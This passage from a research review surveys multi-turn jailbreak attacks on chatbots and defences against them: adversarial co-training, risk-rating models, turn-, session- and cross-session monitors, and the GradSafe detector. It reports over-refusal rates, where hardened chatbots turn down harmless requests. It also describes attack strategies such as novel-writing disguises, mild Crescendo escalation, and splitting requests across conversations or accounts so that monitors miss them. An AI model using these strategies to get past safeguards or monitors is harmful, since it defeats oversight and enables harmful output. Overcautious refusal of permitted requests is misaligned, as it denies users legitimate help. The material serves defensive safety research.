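SafeMTData and MUSE-D each worked best against the attack that produced it. SafeMTData had mixed effects on one-turn attacks. The success rate of jailbreak prompts collected online fell from 32.3% to 12.7%, but the rate rose by about five percentage points for disguised requests and from 3.9% to 9.0% for plain harmful requests. A developer who tested the trained model only with multi-turn conversations would have missed these increases, so multi-turn tests can't replace one-turn tests either.

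The last two rows show that the turn-level credit added little. The percentages are based on 159 requests per attack. Including the harmless but useful turns prevented three successes by ActorAttack and one by TRACE, and allowed one more by MUSE-A. Most of the protection came from replacing replies that were already harmful, which doesn't require working out which earlier turns mattered.

General ability held up fairly well. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 84.5%, compared with 81.0% after SafeMTData, and broad knowledge was unchanged. He and colleagues conclude that their method avoids unnecessary refusals, but their comparison doesn't test harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, which a model could refuse even if it answers examination questions well.

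The TRACE attacker in the table appears to have been trained against the original Qwen2.5-7B. The fall from 87.8% to 9.4% therefore shows that the attacks it had learned mostly stopped working. An attacker trained against the defended model might still succeed.

### Training the attacker and the chatbot together

One way to keep a chatbot from learning to resist only one fixed attack is to keep training the attacker too. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft did this with GRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, using Qwen2.5-7B as the chatbot and Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters as the attackers.

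The attacker first trains alone against a fixed victim. Then the attacker and the chatbot alternate, each training for ten updates while the other stays fixed. The attacker's reward is a score $A$ between 0 and 1, calculated with SEMA's formula. Half of the requests the chatbot trains on are harmful, and its reward on those is $1 - A$. The other half are harmless, and it is rewarded for relevance and detail so that it can't get full marks by refusing everything.

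The attacker's head start matters because blocking weak attacks is easier than writing good ones. If both models start untrained, the chatbot soon blocks nearly every attack, and neither model has much to learn from. Leaving out the head start raised the attack success rate on disguised requests from 21.8% to 32.1%, though the result varied widely between training runs.

| Test | Original chatbot | Trained with 7B attacker | Trained with 14B attacker |
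| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| ASR, disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| ASR, jailbreaks collected online (DAN) | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Answers harmless requests, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

Training against the larger attacker produced a safer chatbot, but it refused about one in nine of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. A chatbot trained with another method, AdvGame, resisted the disguised and collected jailbreaks better (8.5% and 10.3%) but answered only 81.2% of the XSTest requests.

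These results do not show whether training repairs multi-turn weaknesses, because the chatbots in the table were trained against one-turn attackers and tested on single prompts from fixed collections. The attackers adapted during training, but a new attacker trained against each finished chatbot would be a harder test than fixed prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker almost always used the same disguise, a request for help with a thriller or crime novel. This may be why the chatbot improved least on the jailbreaks collected online. Rewarding the attacker for more random wording made the attacks a little more varied, but their strategies remained similar and their success rate fell by about ten percentage points.

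The attackers are more informative about the value of extra turns, because the same team trained one-turn and multi-turn versions with the same kind of reward against the same victim, GPT-4.1. That comparison was missing from the tests of hardened models. The HarmBench success rates were:

| Attacker | One turn, untrained | One turn, trained | Up to five turns, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
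| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0% | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Training raised the one-turn attacker's success rate by 40 to 47 points, and moving to several turns added another 12 to 15. That smaller gain could also come from extra training, since the multi-turn attackers started from the finished one-turn attackers, or from drawing up to five replies instead of one. The gap was wider against Llama-3.1-8B, which neither version had practised on. There, the 14B attacker succeeded 61.0% of the time with one turn and 88.5% with several. GPT-4.1 is also much easier to jailbreak than Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so one message might achieve far less against those models.

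### Teaching the difference between a sensitive subject and an attack

A chatbot trained only on attacks that begin innocently may learn to treat innocent openings as signs of an attack. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) address this in *TRACE*, a third method with that name, by including harmless conversations in the training data. They collected 4,000 attack conversations from five attack methods, added 2,400 ordinary ones, and built 600 that move step by step toward a request that sounds alarming but is harmless. The model can learn from these 600 that a conversation can become more sensitive without being an attack.

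Before each reply, the trained Llama-3.1-8B lists signs of manipulation, such as claims of authority or gradual escalation. It next makes the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one, and rates the risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and declines at 4 or 5. Reinforcement learning penalizes a rating one step too low twice as heavily as a rating one step too high, and penalizes any larger error more heavily still.

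Across seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best rival defence. The model still answered 93.3% of harmless requests on tests of over-refusal. The training data included nothing from two of the seven attacks, which makes this a better test than most. But all seven attacks follow strategies that people designed, so it is still unknown how the model would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

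### What a monitor can see

Instead of retraining the chatbot, a developer can add a monitor that decides whether the conversation may continue. Li and colleagues' systematic review classifies monitors by how much text they check. A turn-level monitor checks only the current message, the reply and perhaps a little nearby context. A session-level monitor checks one whole conversation. A cross-session monitor can link several conversations.

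Suppose a user asks four harmless questions that together lead to a forbidden request. Each question looks ordinary to a turn-level monitor, but a session-level monitor can detect where they lead. If the user asks each question in a new conversation and combines the answers, only a cross-session monitor could detect the attack, and only if it can link the conversations. That would be difficult if the user spread them across separate accounts or different companies' chatbots.

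Li and colleagues call turn-level protection "structurally insufficient". They are right that it is insufficient for recognising the user's intent, but a monitor that reads each reply can still stop a harmful answer without knowing how the user arrived at it. Their argument is strongest when the user splits the request so finely that no single reply is harmful.

One session-level monitor is a separate model, trained on human-labelled conversations, that warns the chatbot of hidden intent. It reduced attack success by 51.2%, according to *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025). The monitor in *THRD* (2026) needs no training. It assesses the whole conversation history and also checks the chatbot's replies, but the result of a reply check affects only the next turn. This design assumes that one partly helpful reply seldom completes an attack. That assumption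 is risky against an attacker such as SEMA-Auto, which often succeeds within two turns.

TurnGate, by Shen and colleagues, learns to pass or block at every turn. Its training originally credited each decision with its own reward and all later ones. Wei and colleagues shortened that window to the next $K$ turns:

$$A_i^{(K)} = r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_{\min(i+K,\,T)}.$$

A decision at turn 1 of a five-turn conversation is judged only by that turn's reward when $K = 0$, and by the rewards from all five turns with the full window. The monitor reads the same conversation in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor can ignore earlier messages.

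At TurnGate's original cut-off for blocking, longer windows generally worked better. The difference nearly vanished once the researchers used separate data to choose a suitable cut-off for each version. Scores on their main measure, which balances missed attacks against mistaken blocks, then had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points across windows. Short-sighted rewards had usually made attackers less effective, but a monitor needs less credit from later turns, probably because its decision to pass or block can be graded immediately.

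### When harmless conversations look like attacks

A monitor's false alarms depend on which harmless conversations its developers try it on. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied a detector called GradSafe, which looks inside the model. It asks how the model's parameters would have to change to make a compliant opening such as "Sure" more likely after the user's text. For harmful requests, these changes tend to point in a similar direction, so the detector measures how closely a new text matches it:

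$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla \text{loss}(x, \text{"Sure"}),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\right).$$

To apply the detector to a conversation, the researchers scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They tested whether it could distinguish 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from two sets of harmless ones. With 183 polished harmless conversations written by a language model, the detector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless conversation 98% of the time. With 2,000 real harmless conversations, the ROC-AUC was 0.76. A cut-off chosen on the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones.

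On real conversations, scoring one message at a time worked best, because harmless messages diluted the signal from harmful ones when they were scored together. Context may still help other monitors, since GradSafe measures a mixture of messages without working out where they lead, and this version wasn't given the chatbot's replies. Against 149 successful Crescendo attacks, whose messages stay mild, scoring single messages was no better than chance, and scoring longer groups ranked the attacks below ordinary conversations. The detector was also close to chance on Qwen2.5-7B.

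Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of harmless conversations. It would catch 90 attacks and interrupt 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real.
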